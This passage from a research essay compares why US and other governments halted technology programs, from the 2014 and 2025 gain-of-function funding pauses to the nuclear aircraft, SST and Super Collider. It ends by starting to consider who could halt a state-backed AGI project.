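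Kennedy, the Labour ministers of 1964 and Carter all tried to cancel programs that earlier governments had started, so none of them had to defend the original decision. Only Kennedy succeeded, ending the nuclear aircraft program ten weeks after taking office. The Labour ministers moved against Concorde within days of taking office, and Carter opposed the Clinch River reactor, but neither government managed to cancel its program.

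## The pause in funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

The halts described so far were meant to be permanent, except for the halt in biological weapons production during the 1969 review. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding one kind of virus research while it decided whether the work should continue and under what rules. Officials expected to need less than a year but took more than three.

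Gain-of-function research gives an organism, such as a virus, new or stronger properties. Much of it raises no special concern. The pause covered experiments that might make a respiratory virus deadlier or more contagious, and so might start a pandemic if the virus escaped.

### The bird flu papers and the accidents

In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two research teams had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human influenza. The board first asked the journals to leave out details that might help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it changed its mind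 and supported full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

The researchers had meanwhile stopped voluntarily. In January 2012, 39 scientists announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this type, which they extended to about a year. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), adopted seven criteria for funding such work on H5N1. The first, which Epstein considers the most important, was that the virus could also arise through natural evolution. If it could not, studying it would mainly protect people against its escape from the laboratory that made it.

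In 2014 federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax samples that should have been inactivated, found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed decades earlier, and contaminated cultures of a mild bird flu with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they weakened the argument that researchers could be trusted to contain an enhanced virus, because they happened in laboratories that should have had some of the best safety procedures in the country.

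In July, scientists in the Cambridge Working Group called for researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had credibly quantified the risks and benefits and compared the experiments with safer ones. A rival group, Scientists for Science, included the lead researchers from both bird flu teams. It replied that the work was essential and could be done safely, and that its benefits were hard to assess in advance because research often produces unexpected results.

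### What the government stopped

On October 17, 2014, the U.S. government announced that it would release no new money for projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Researchers could still study natural strains, unless the tests were likely to enhance the viruses in these ways. The pause applied to every federal agency, so researchers could not move a blocked project to another agency.

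The pause was less strict for work already under way. In answers to common questions that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said that it had stopped work funded by contracts, but that the pause was voluntary for work funded by existing grants. Officials also asked researchers without federal money to stop voluntarily. Grant holders could therefore continue with the money they already had but could not count on more, because the pause covered continuation funding as well as new awards. NIH kept accepting applications during the pause.

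The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause, then discussed the details with each investigator. *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* (Root, 2014) reported that the agency had let some MERS and influenza studies resume by late December 2014. NIH director Francis Collins told the New York Times in 2017 that the pause had affected 21 projects in total and that 10 were later exempted, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Five of the exemptions were for influenza and five for MERS, The Blaze (2017) reported.

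Nearly half of the affected projects got an exemption. These may have had the best claim to urgency, since MERS was a recent disease that was still killing people. But the agency that decided whether a project was urgent had also chosen to fund it.

### A review that could not measure the risk

The advisory board was supposed to deliver recommendations within six months, and the government to turn them into a policy in another three. The board took about 19 months, until May 2016, and the government took about 19 more.

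The board's two tasks were to advise on the design of a risk and benefit assessment and to recommend how to evaluate future proposals (NSABB, 2015). NIH hired the company Gryphon Scientific to do the assessment and separately commissioned an ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*. The National Academies held public symposia in December 2014 and March 2016.

Gryphon's study took eight months, ran to about 1,000 pages, and examined laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and possible benefits. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, told the board that the assessment was comparative, estimating how much riskier modified viruses were than the natural strains laboratories already handled.

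NIH had also asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but Gryphon could not supply it. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) explains that the United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had. Human error was the largest source of risk. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet Gryphon found only one set of human error rates measured in biological laboratories, so it took most of its figures from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power.

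The lack of absolute risk estimates affected the whole review. If an experiment is ten times as risky as ordinary work with the same virus, whether people would accept it depends on the ordinary risk. Many would accept the increase if that risk were one pandemic in a billion years of laboratory work, but few would if it were one in a thousand years. Ritterson and Casagrande write that the lack of absolute numbers left unclear how much risk was acceptable to begin with, and that this distracted from the policy questions.

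The board recommended extra review for research likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. This definition applied to any organism, depending on what the experiment might create, whereas the pause had relied on a list of three kinds of virus. The board also proposed eight principles, which required, among other things, that the potential benefits justify the risks, that no safer method could answer the same question equally well, and that the pathogen be one that could arise naturally.

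### How funding resumed

In January 2017, days before President Obama left office, the White House science office issued guidance based largely on these recommendations. The guidance left the pause in place and described the kind of review process each department needed before it could fund the work again. HHS adopted its framework on December 19, 2017, and NIH lifted its pause the same day with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

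Under the framework, scientists first judged a proposal on its merits, and were told not to rate it higher or lower because it involved an enhanced pathogen. NIH staff then checked whether it fell within the definition. If it did, a group at HHS, NIH's parent department, reviewed it before NIH could decide whether to fund it. The White House guidance had required projects to satisfy all eight of its principles. HHS asked its reviewers only to "consider" them, which seems to have allowed a strong benefit to outweigh a failure on another point.

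HHS reviewed only four proposals in about seven years. Two were projects the pause had frozen, and HHS approved both in 2018 after changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. It funded only the less dangerous parts of the third proposal and rejected the fourth in 2024. No other department set up a review process, so the 2014 pause legally continued for the other departments.

Four is surprisingly few, given that 63 of 361 respondents in a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites said their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the term. The other explanation for the gap is that most of the research the framework was meant to cover was never referred for review.

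### Was the scope clear?

Applying the scope required a prediction, although its wording looked precise. Some researchers objected that nobody can know the properties of a virus before making it, since otherwise the experiment would be unnecessary. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on expectations, because waiting for the result defeats its purpose. That is right, but someone still has to decide whose expectations count, and in this case the funding agency usually did.

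The best-known dispute concerned an NIH grant that included coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH decided that the work fell outside the pause, but told the researchers to stop and report back if any modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, of having funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Fauci denied it. They were using the term differently. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that required special review under federal policy. (NIH has said that the viruses in this project were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have produced it, and the origin of the pandemic is still unresolved.)

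The growth limit in the Wuhan grant was a useful idea because it replaced part of the prediction with something researchers could measure. But it depended on the researchers to report the result, and it applied only after they had made the virus.

### Setting a condition for resuming work

The condition for ending the pause was clear. Funding would resume when the government adopted a new policy. Officials did not have to show that laboratories had become safer or that the risk was below some limit.

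This kind of condition was more practical than a safety threshold, which would have required a reliable estimate of the risk and an agreement about how much risk to accept. The review produced neither. If officials had promised in 2014 to wait for both, the pause might have become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. But the condition depended on the government finishing its own work, so the government could prolong the pause by working slowly. Nothing happened when the one-year target passed. The delay had little effect on officials, while some researchers spent years not knowing whether to continue their projects.

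Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told CIDRAP in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that he would have liked to see the framework working properly before the pause ended. A government could send a few proposals through a new review process and publish the decisions before lifting the pause for everyone else. The low number of reviews after 2017 makes this look like good advice, since a trial might have shown early that few projects were reaching the department.

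### Work outside federal funding

The pause could not stop research that other governments or private funders paid for. Epstein points out that the executive branch needs authority from Congress to control what Americans do with their own money, and has no authority over other countries' research. Scientists with other funding were only asked to pause, and could ignore the request. It is uncertain how much of this work went on between 2014 and 2017, partly because the pause did not require anyone outside the government to report it.

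The 2012 pause had reached further geographically, because scientists in several countries had agreed to it themselves. But it depended on their consent, and they ended it when they judged that the conditions for resuming the work had been met in some countries and nearly met in others.

### The scientific dispute afterwards

The review did not settle the argument. Collins said in 2017 that the new process would help researchers do the work safely and in a way that benefited public health. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, he also told reporters that the policy was not a large change, since NIH had continued to fund some gain-of-function experiments during the moratorium. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the bird flu studies, planned to propose experiments he had been unable to do. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist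 at Boston University, was glad researchers finally had some clarity.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, had welcomed the pause and called the framework "a small step forward". His main objection was to its requirement that no safer method be able to answer the same question. If a researcher asks whether a particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the proposal will always meet this requirement. Lipsitch doubted the answer was worth much, because every natural strain is different. A reviewer who asked instead how best to prepare for a pandemic might find many safer alternatives.

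The most important disagreement was probably about how useful the research was, and a better estimate of accident rates would not have resolved it. Supporters believed that knowing what a virus could become would help with vaccines and recognizing dangerous strains early. Critics doubted that health officials could do much with that knowledge. Inglesby noted that experts still disagreed about whether such projects were useful for monitoring natural outbreaks, yet the framework exempted surveillance work from review.

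### A second pause, from 2025

After Covid-19 the government tightened the rules again. A May 2024 policy extended review to pathogens that could cause moderate as well as severe disease, and removed the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. It also dropped the requirement that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, which Epstein calls the policy's biggest surprise. The policy gave institutions a year to prepare.

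The policy never took effect as planned. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. The order ended funding for such research in China and other "countries of concern", and suspended it at home until a new policy was ready.

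The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on July 20, 2026, more than 14 months later. It forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any biological agent. The ban covers research that could produce one of seven listed outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, and could also seriously harm society. For this research, the pause has become close to a permanent ban, though only on federal funding.

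| | 2014 pause | 2025 pause |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work likely to enhance influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | Potentially dangerous gain-of-function work on biological agents generally |
| Projects paused | 21, of which 10 later got exemptions | 40 |
| Time allowed for a new policy | Less than a year | 120 days |
| Time taken | 38 months, for HHS | More than 14 months |
| Condition for resuming | A new policy | A new policy, agency guidance and a working review body |

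The new policy did not immediately release the paused projects. Agencies had until October 18 to create a single independent review body and until November 17 to issue guidance. NIH said in its July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that it would keep the projects on hold until both the review body and the guidance were in place. It would then process the projects under the new rules, so none is guaranteed to resume when the suspension ends.

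About half of the 40 projects concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd main target for a rule about catastrophic risk. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to the same report. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was intended to discourage infectious disease research in general.

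The wording gives them reason to worry. The policy bans research with a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes, but allows research that "could potentially" lead to one if the review body finds it falls outside the ban. Researchers who misjudge the difference may lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. According to a footnote, reviewers should also weigh possible medical benefits, which is hard to reconcile with an outright ban.

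The government still cannot directly stop privately funded work, and the policy acknowledges that this would take a new law. But it uses federal money as leverage by requiring institutions that receive federal life sciences funds to look for this kind of research in their privately funded projects too, and to report it every year. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar rules, though the policy warns that refusing may affect its chances of getting federal money later.

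### What caused the two pauses

The officials who announced both pauses gave safety as the reason, and in 2014 NIH kept accepting applications for the same kind of research, so budget pressure does not explain either pause.

The most important factor in the 2014 pause was evidence from a series of accidents at federal laboratories, which officials named as the reason for their decision. People had feared an escape since at least 2011, but before the accidents that fear had led only to a voluntary pause and stricter funding criteria. Without the accidents, the government would probably have kept funding the research under the oversight rules it was still developing, the latest of which it had issued three weeks before the pause.

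Leadership is a weaker explanation for the first pause, since Obama had been president throughout the bird flu controversy. Still, his administration had already asked laboratories to stop briefly and check their safety procedures, and another president might have done nothing more.

The second pause, in 2025, probably required both the pandemic and a change of president. Leadership mattered more this time, but Trump's presidency cannot alone explain the pause, because HHS had lifted the first one in December 2017 under his own administration. Covid-19 then made the danger of a laboratory escape a major political issue. Biden faced the same issue and chose stricter review over a halt, and there was still no conclusive evidence about the origin of the virus when Trump returned to office.

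The pause was also easier because few people had a stake in the research. It first affected 21 projects, whereas the nuclear aircraft program had employed more than 7,000 people. Officials in 2014 also didn't treat foreign laboratories as rivals. The purpose of the research was to publish findings that any country could use against a pandemic, so the United States would lose little if someone else made the discovery first. By 2025 the government did see China as a threat in this field, but it responded by cutting off money for research there and suspending its own research.

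## Whether budget, evidence or leadership drove the halts

Evidence played some part in all seven halts compared here. Budget pressure made no difference in three of them, and leadership made no difference in two. When Congress ended a program, cost was decisive. When a president or an agency stopped one, the main reason was usually a finding that the work was of little use or might do harm. New leaders sped up halts more often than they caused them.

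A cause is decisive if the program would probably still have been running three years later without it. Two causes can both be decisive if neither would have been enough alone. A contributing cause made the halt more likely or earlier, and an absent cause had no visible effect. Confidence is high where documents, votes or a close comparison leave little room for another interpretation, medium where the timing supports the rating, and low where the rating rests on a guess about what someone else would have done. The Clinch River reactor also belongs in the comparison because Congress eventually ended it.

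| Halt | Budget | Evidence | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear aircraft, 1961 | Contributing (medium): a first flight would cost another $1 billion, but defense spending was rising | Decisive (medium): missiles worked, and the aircraft had no agreed mission | Contributing (medium): Kennedy acted sooner than another president might have |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Absent (high): the weapons cost very little | Decisive (high): advisers thought chemical weapons deterred an enemy and biological ones did not | Decisive (low): Laird asked for a review that his predecessors had not |
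| Supersonic transport, 1971 | Decisive (medium): the yearly request more than tripled in a weak economy | Decisive (medium): noise and pollution made the program a public issue | Contributing (low): opponents kept forcing votes, and the last margins were small |
| Clinch River reactor, 1983 | Decisive (medium): a financing plan made senators face the full cost | Contributing (low): a film of a failed safety test may have moved some votes | Absent (medium): Carter could not end it, and it ended under Reagan, who supported it |
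| Super Collider, 1993 | Decisive (high): its price doubled while Congress was looking for cuts | Contributing (low): other physicists disputed its practical benefits | Absent (medium): Clinton's support was weak, but he was about 70 votes short |
| Virus research pause, 2014 | Absent (high): the government kept accepting applications | Decisive (high): officials acted after accidents at federal laboratories | Contributing (low): another president might have stopped at safety checks |
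| Virus research pause, 2025 | Absent (high): officials gave safety as the reason | Decisive (low): the pandemic made a laboratory escape a political issue, though its origin is unresolved | Decisive (medium): Trump chose a halt where Biden had chosen stricter review |

Two of these ratings are especially debatable. Kennedy would count as decisive if the period considered were one year instead of three, because Eisenhower had just kept the aircraft program going. The campaign against the supersonic transport (SST) counts as evidence because it spread findings about noise and pollution. But those findings influenced senators mainly after voters had heard them, so public opinion could reasonably count as a separate cause.

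The contrast between Congress and the executive partly reflects their different jobs. Congress votes on sums of money, while presidents and agency heads receive reviews of whether a weapon or an experiment is worth having. Members who vote against an appropriation also tend to cite cost, whatever their reasons, so the ratings may overstate how much cost mattered.

### When cost growth became decisive

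In 1994 the Congressional Research Service compared 30 large American science and technology projects. According to AIP's *CRS Analyzes Federal Big Science Projects* (1994), cost growth ranged from about 1.5 to 8 times the original estimate among the terminated projects, and from nothing to 3.4 times among the continuing ones. A project whose cost had doubled could therefore be in either group, and the continuing projects still had time to become more expensive.

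The researchers also found that Congress had caused many of the overruns by providing less money than the projects needed to stay on schedule, which delayed them and raised their total cost. Weak political support can therefore cause an overrun as well as result from one, and some of the terminated projects may have been losing support before their costs rose.

A large overrun most endangered a program when much of the money had yet to be spent and Congress had to take it from something else. The 1990 budget law put the Super Collider in this position. Kevles explains in *Good-bye to the SSC* that the law limited growth in each broad category of spending to the rate of inflation and barred Congress from moving savings between categories, so cuts to defense could not pay for science. An official of the physicists' professional society called the project "perhaps the most divisive issue ever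 to confront the physics community."

Kevles compared how returning House members voted on the collider with their votes on other issues. Both conservatives and liberals opposed it, liberals in greater proportion. Many opponents wanted to reduce the deficit, but others objected to paying for a collider while Congress was cutting health care, vaccination and education. That same year, Congress funded several new high-energy physics projects. The budget pressure came largely from programs competing for money, and the collider was big enough to be worth trying to cut.

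The political scientist Peter deLeon counted a government's fiscal condition among the factors that affect whether it ends a policy, according to APPAM's *An Exploration of Policy and Program Termination*. The government's finances help explain why Congress wanted cuts in 1993, but not why it canceled the collider and kept the space station, which cost far more.

A project's size and the stability of its estimated cost may explain some of the other results. The same 1994 study covered LIGO, an observatory for detecting gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space. Members of Congress and scientists had disputed its cost from the start, it had no foreign partner, and many physicists considered it a high-risk experiment. But its estimated cost had risen only from $340 million to $356 million. Congress kept paying for it, and LIGO made the first direct detection of gravitational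 waves in 2015. Riordan (2016) thinks a smaller American collider would probably have survived the cuts of the early 1990s too.

### Low usefulness and harm

Officials often had evidence against a program for years before they acted on it. According to Smithsonian magazine, many physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that nuclear flight "perhaps bordered on lunacy" with the technology of the time. Kennedy cancelled the nuclear aircraft thirteen years after the first expert warnings. Congress ended the SST about seven years after the Oklahoma City tests, and Clinch River eight years after its economic case had collapsed.

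Findings that a technology has little use are slow to stop a program because supporters can promise that the next version will be better. According to GAO, the Atomic Energy Commission warned during one of the nuclear aircraft program's many changes of direction that it would be deplorable to develop a reactor capable of sustained flight and then discover that nobody had a requirement for it. Officials continued despite the warning, since a better reactor might have created the requirement. That hope became much harder to defend once submarines and missiles were doing the job intended for the aircraft.

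Findings of harm can halt a program faster. In 2014, the government paused virus research within months of the laboratory accidents. But harm alone did not end programs that officials still thought useful. Nerve gas caused most of the scandals of 1968 and 1969, but Nixon kept chemical weapons. Carter warned for four years that plutonium from breeder reactors could spread nuclear weapons, but Congress kept funding the Clinch River reactor. The government also resumed funding the virus research, whose supporters still expected it to help against pandemics. Evidence of harm seems to prompt officials to review a program, but whether they give it up permanently seems to depend more on how useful they think it is.

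The SST faced both kinds of evidence, though their dates are less clear than they look. *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos 1976) traces much of the later opposition to Boeing's change of design in October 1968, which probably made the sonic boom about 40 percent stronger. If that is right, an important part of the evidence was only two and a half years old when Congress voted to end the program. But the redesign cannot have been enough by itself to end the program, because the Senate supported the SST by 58 votes to 22 more than a year later. It probably strengthened campaigners' case in the public debate of 1970.

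### Presidents who ended programs and presidents who lost

In the autumn of 1969, Nixon decided to continue the SST and, two months later, to give up biological weapons. His science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had advised against both programs. Nixon followed the advice on biological weapons, where only the Joint Chiefs disagreed and they soon relented. He rejected it on the SST, which manufacturers and powerful senators supported and which he saw as a matter of American leadership in aviation.

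Nixon therefore reached opposite decisions with the same adviser, which makes it hard to explain either one by his general attitude to technology. The result also depended on Congress. Nixon overruled his reviewers on the SST, but Congress refused to fund it eighteen months later.

Clinton's lobbying in 1993 helped save the space station by one vote. He did much less for the collider, which lost by 130 votes. Kevles considers him far less active on its behalf than Bush had been, but the House had already voted against the collider under Bush. Presidential lobbying can decide a close vote, but it probably could not have reversed the collider's defeat.

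Kennedy and Carter each tried to end a program that had strong supporters in Congress, and only Kennedy succeeded. He acted before the 1974 law that limited withholding money, he had a substitute that was visibly working, and the agencies began closing the contracts within days. Carter worked under the new law while Congress kept providing construction money. These differences explain the results better than determination does, since Carter kept trying for four years.

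### Conditions the halted programs shared

Five conditions recur among the halts, but most of them also occur among programs that survived.

| Condition | Halts where it was present | Halts where it was missing | Survivors that also had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An available substitute | Nuclear aircraft, biological weapons, SST, Clinch River; partly the collider | Both virus research pauses | Concorde |
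| A weak or concentrated constituency | Biological weapons, collider, both pauses | Nuclear aircraft, SST, Clinch River | None clearly |
| No working product | Nuclear aircraft, SST, Clinch River, collider | Biological weapons, both pauses | Concorde in 1964, space station in 1993 |
| A recent change of government or legislature | All except the 2014 pause | The 2014 pause | Concorde in 1964, space station in 1993 |
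| A regular vote or review of the program itself | Nuclear aircraft, SST, Clinch River, collider | Biological weapons, both pauses | Space station |

The two groups differ most in whether a program's constituency was weak or concentrated, although three programs with many defenders also ended. The number of contracts can be a misleading measure of how broad a program's support is. The collider's research grants reached universities in about 30 states, but Kevles notes that five states got most of the procurement money, with Texas getting the largest share.

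None of the halted programs had both a working product and a broad constituency. Biological weapons worked but had few defenders, while the nuclear aircraft, the SST and Clinch River had many defenders but no working product. Concorde had both by 1974, when it was flying and thousands of people were building it, and the British and French governments finished it although its market had almost disappeared. With so few programs, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, but it is plausible because a working product weakens the argument that the money is being wasted, and a broad constituency makes a halt politically difficult.

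Halts often followed a recent change of government, but this is weaker evidence that leadership drove them than the frequency suggests. A new Congress takes office every two years, so half of all years are the first year of one. Congress ended three programs, all in such years, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The House had also voted against the collider in June 1992, near the end of a Congress. Changes of president are rarer and probably matter more, because a new president and his appointees can end a program without admitting a mistake of their own.

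Regular budget decisions gave opponents repeated chances to end a program, but opponents also lost repeatedly. Congress voted 22 times in ten years on whether to end the space station and kept it every time. Whether officials could reject a program by itself seems to have mattered more, because stopping one that is part of a larger package puts the rest of the package at risk. Opponents of the SST obtained a separate vote in March 1971, and opponents of the collider forced one in October 1993. Kissinger's staff separated biological weapons from chemical ones before Nixon had to choose.

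Some programs could also shrink more easily than others. *Downsizing big science* (Lambright, 1998) distinguishes between agencies that resist cuts, those that try to soften the effects, and those that do some of each. Shrinking helped the nuclear aircraft program last as long as it did and helped save the space station, while the collider's physicists refused to reduce its energy.

### How officials judged the foreign programs

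The United States knew little about Soviet work on nuclear-powered aircraft. *Swallow and Caspian Sea* (Garthoff, 2016) traces what the secret national intelligence estimates, the joint judgments of American intelligence agencies, said on the subject. In November 1957, analysts had no positive evidence of Soviet research on nuclear-powered aircraft but thought it was probably under way. By February 1960, they still had not identified a specific program, and they doubted that the Soviet Union would have nuclear-powered bombers in service by mid-1964.

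Air Force intelligence objected to eight of the eleven later estimates that Garthoff counts, each time expecting faster Soviet progress. From 1960 on, no other agency joined its objections. The Air Force wanted an American nuclear bomber and was the program's main customer, so officials had reason to treat its warnings with caution, though this does not prove that its analysts were insincere.

Aviation Week's *1958*, a look back at the magazine's story about a Soviet nuclear bomber in flight, calls the affair an elaborate hoax and says it prolonged American funding for a few years. It probably affected only the funding, since the Pentagon dropped its flight plans the summer after the story ran.

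The American program also alarmed Soviet officials. Soviet intelligence learned of an American test flight in December 1955, in which a bomber carried a reactor to test its shielding. Officials took it as a successful step toward a nuclear-powered bomber, which encouraged Soviet researchers. Supporters of the American program later cited Soviet progress to argue for more money, so each country's program helped to justify the other, although neither was close to producing a useful aircraft.

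Kennedy turned out to be right to dismiss the Soviet aircraft. Soviet engineers had the same shielding problem, and long-range missiles weakened the case for the aircraft in the Soviet Union too.

American officials discounted the Soviet biological weapons program in 1969 for a different reason. They expected to answer a biological attack with other weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* says Boris Yeltsin's later admission confirmed what Americans had long known, though they had badly underestimated the program's scale. Nixon's advisers were probably right that an American biological arsenal would have added little to deterrence, but if they hoped the American example would restrain the Soviet Union, it did not.

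Concorde influenced the American SST program for most of its life. In 1961 American officials considered working with Britain, France or both, then chose to build a faster aircraft alone. Bugos argues that Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 set the program's pace from then on. When Britain cancelled a related military aircraft in 1965, American officials felt able to slow down a little. In 1969, Concorde's approaching first supersonic flight probably encouraged Nixon to continue the program.

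Congress rejected the American supersonic transport after Concorde had flown, so the case for matching the foreign program must have weakened as Concorde advanced. The members who doubted that airlines would buy Concorde were right. Bugos thought in 1976 that a clear commercial success for Concorde would have increased support for a second American attempt.

The collider had a foreign counterpart, but not in a hostile country. Kevles writes that during the Cold War, particle physics had served as a kind of insurance against a Soviet discovery with military uses. In 1993 Senator Dave Durenberger of Minnesota said he would have been willing to keep funding the collider if the country had been competing scientifically with a superpower like the former Soviet Union and the project had strengthened national security. The economist Linda Cohen, interviewed by Michaud, described a similar loss of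 purpose in energy research, where funding "dropped like a rock" after oil became cheaper.

Opponents of the collider wanted Americans to join CERN's project instead. Time's *The $2 Billion Hole* reported that CERN's machine would be less powerful but had a good chance of doing comparable science. Congress was right that the science could continue elsewhere, though the United States gave up its lead in the field.

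In all four cases, American officials thought they could accept the other country's success, either because other weapons protected against the danger or because the United States would lose only sales or scientific prestige. They did not base their decisions to stop on an expectation that the other country would stop too. All four foreign programs continued after the American ones ended.

### Were these technologies failing anyway?

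A skeptic could argue that governments gave up very little in these cases. The nuclear aircraft had no mission, airlines did not need the SST, and the case for Clinch River depended on a uranium shortage that never came. On this view, ending these programs was sensible, but it is weak evidence about whether a government could give up a technology that worked and that it wanted.

Matthijs Maas replies in a Verfassungsblog essay that hindsight makes abandoned technologies look more hopeless than they were. People forget the dangerous weapons that governments planned but never built. An early halt also means that nobody goes on to solve the remaining problems, which might have shown that the technology could work.

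Foreign programs offer a better test than hindsight because they show what happened when other governments continued. Soviet engineers working on a nuclear aircraft did not solve the shielding problem. Britain and France built Concorde, which flew well, but almost no airlines bought it. The skeptic's objection is therefore strong for the nuclear aircraft and the SST, although the Soviet effort was too limited to prove that nuclear flight was impossible.

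The objection is weaker for the other two programs. The American collider was feasible, since CERN's collider worked and made the discovery physicists had most wanted from the American one. The American biological weapons program had working weapons when Nixon ended it, and Issues in Science and Technology describes it as having reached fruition. The Soviet Union went on to build a much larger program.

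Even so, the officials who ended these programs believed the country could do without them. Laird thought biological weapons had no deterrent value, and members of Congress thought the collider's discoveries could wait or happen in Europe. The cases show that a government can stop a technology that works, but none involved a technology that most of the responsible officials expected to bring a decisive military or economic advantage.

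Maas's essay in Verfassungsblog lists some cases that come closer. The United States declined to pursue nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several other exotic weapons, which Maas attributes to concerns about risk and to treaty commitments. Edward Teller planned a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas believes that states have held back more often than their interests would predict, and that the list would be longer if secret or forgotten cases were known. But the essay gives each example only a phrase or two, too little to establish what the officials believed they were giving up.

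Maas also identifies features that seem to have made past restraint easier, including a long and uncertain path to a useful product with no profit along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike of the technology. The nuclear aircraft faced such a path, the military largely controlled the biological weapons program, and the SST was unpopular by 1970. His list supports part of the skeptic's case, because a technology that becomes profitable early would be harder to stop.

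Countries outside the sample have given up nuclear weapons, which are more plainly valuable than anything the United States gave up in these cases. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) includes short case studies of Sweden and Kazakhstan. Sweden could have built a bomb by the late 1950s but formally abandoned its program in 1968. Its leaders thought a small arsenal would deter little and might draw the country into a war, and they wanted the money for the welfare state. Kazakhstan inherited a large Soviet arsenal in 1991 and hesitated to give it up, but had done so by 1995 with American money and technical help.

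Public opposition contributed in both countries, but Harrison estimates that protests raised the chance of giving up the weapons by only 1 to 15 percentage points in Sweden and 5 to 15 in Kazakhstan. These numbers are rough guesses, since he spent just a few hours on each case and has taken part in protests himself. Like the American governments, both also had other reasons to stop. Sweden's leaders had come to doubt that the weapons would make the country safer, and Kazakhstan received help in return for giving them up.

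### Few cases, nearly all American

Seven halts and a handful of programs that survived are too few to show how much each cause matters in general. With three causes and five conditions to compare, there are more possible explanations than independent cases, so some combination will always seem to fit. The halts are also not fully independent, since two concern the same field of research, and Nixon and DuBridge were involved in both the biological weapons and SST decisions.

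The choice of cases also favors programs that ended in public or left good archives. A government that quietly stopped a secret program, or persuaded its own scientists not to propose one, would not appear in the sample. The Soviet nuclear aircraft program shows how little evidence a secret halt may leave. According to Garthoff, American analysts in July 1963 could still say only that the program seemed delayed and might have been reduced or cancelled.

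The American system of government may also have shaped the results. Congress can vote against a program that the president supports, and it did so three times in these cases. In Britain the cabinet normally controls a majority in Parliament, so a similar vote against the government's own project would be much less likely. In the Soviet Union a few party and military leaders could stop a program without any public vote. The importance of cost in the congressional cases may therefore reflect how Congress works as much as how technology programs are halted in general. The few foreign cases differ too much from one another to settle the question.

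## Who could halt a state-backed AI project

The US government paid for nearly all the work in the American programs it ended, so the work largely stopped when the funding ended. Frontier AI is mostly a private business. Companies build the leading American models with money from investors and customers, and the government influences them through contracts, regulation and pressure. Who could halt a state-backed AI project therefore depends on how the government takes part.

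### Forms the project could take

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites this recommendation and considers what a single project under direct government control would need to be safe.

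In its plan, the commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress could still refuse to fund the next year of a contract, but the government would then usually owe the company a cancellation charge.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, prefers an international laboratory. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a "CERN for AI" in which a growing coalition of companies and countries would first build secure chips and data centers, then agree on a safety plan, and only then develop AI far beyond human ability. He says his definition leaves some details open, including how the members would make decisions.

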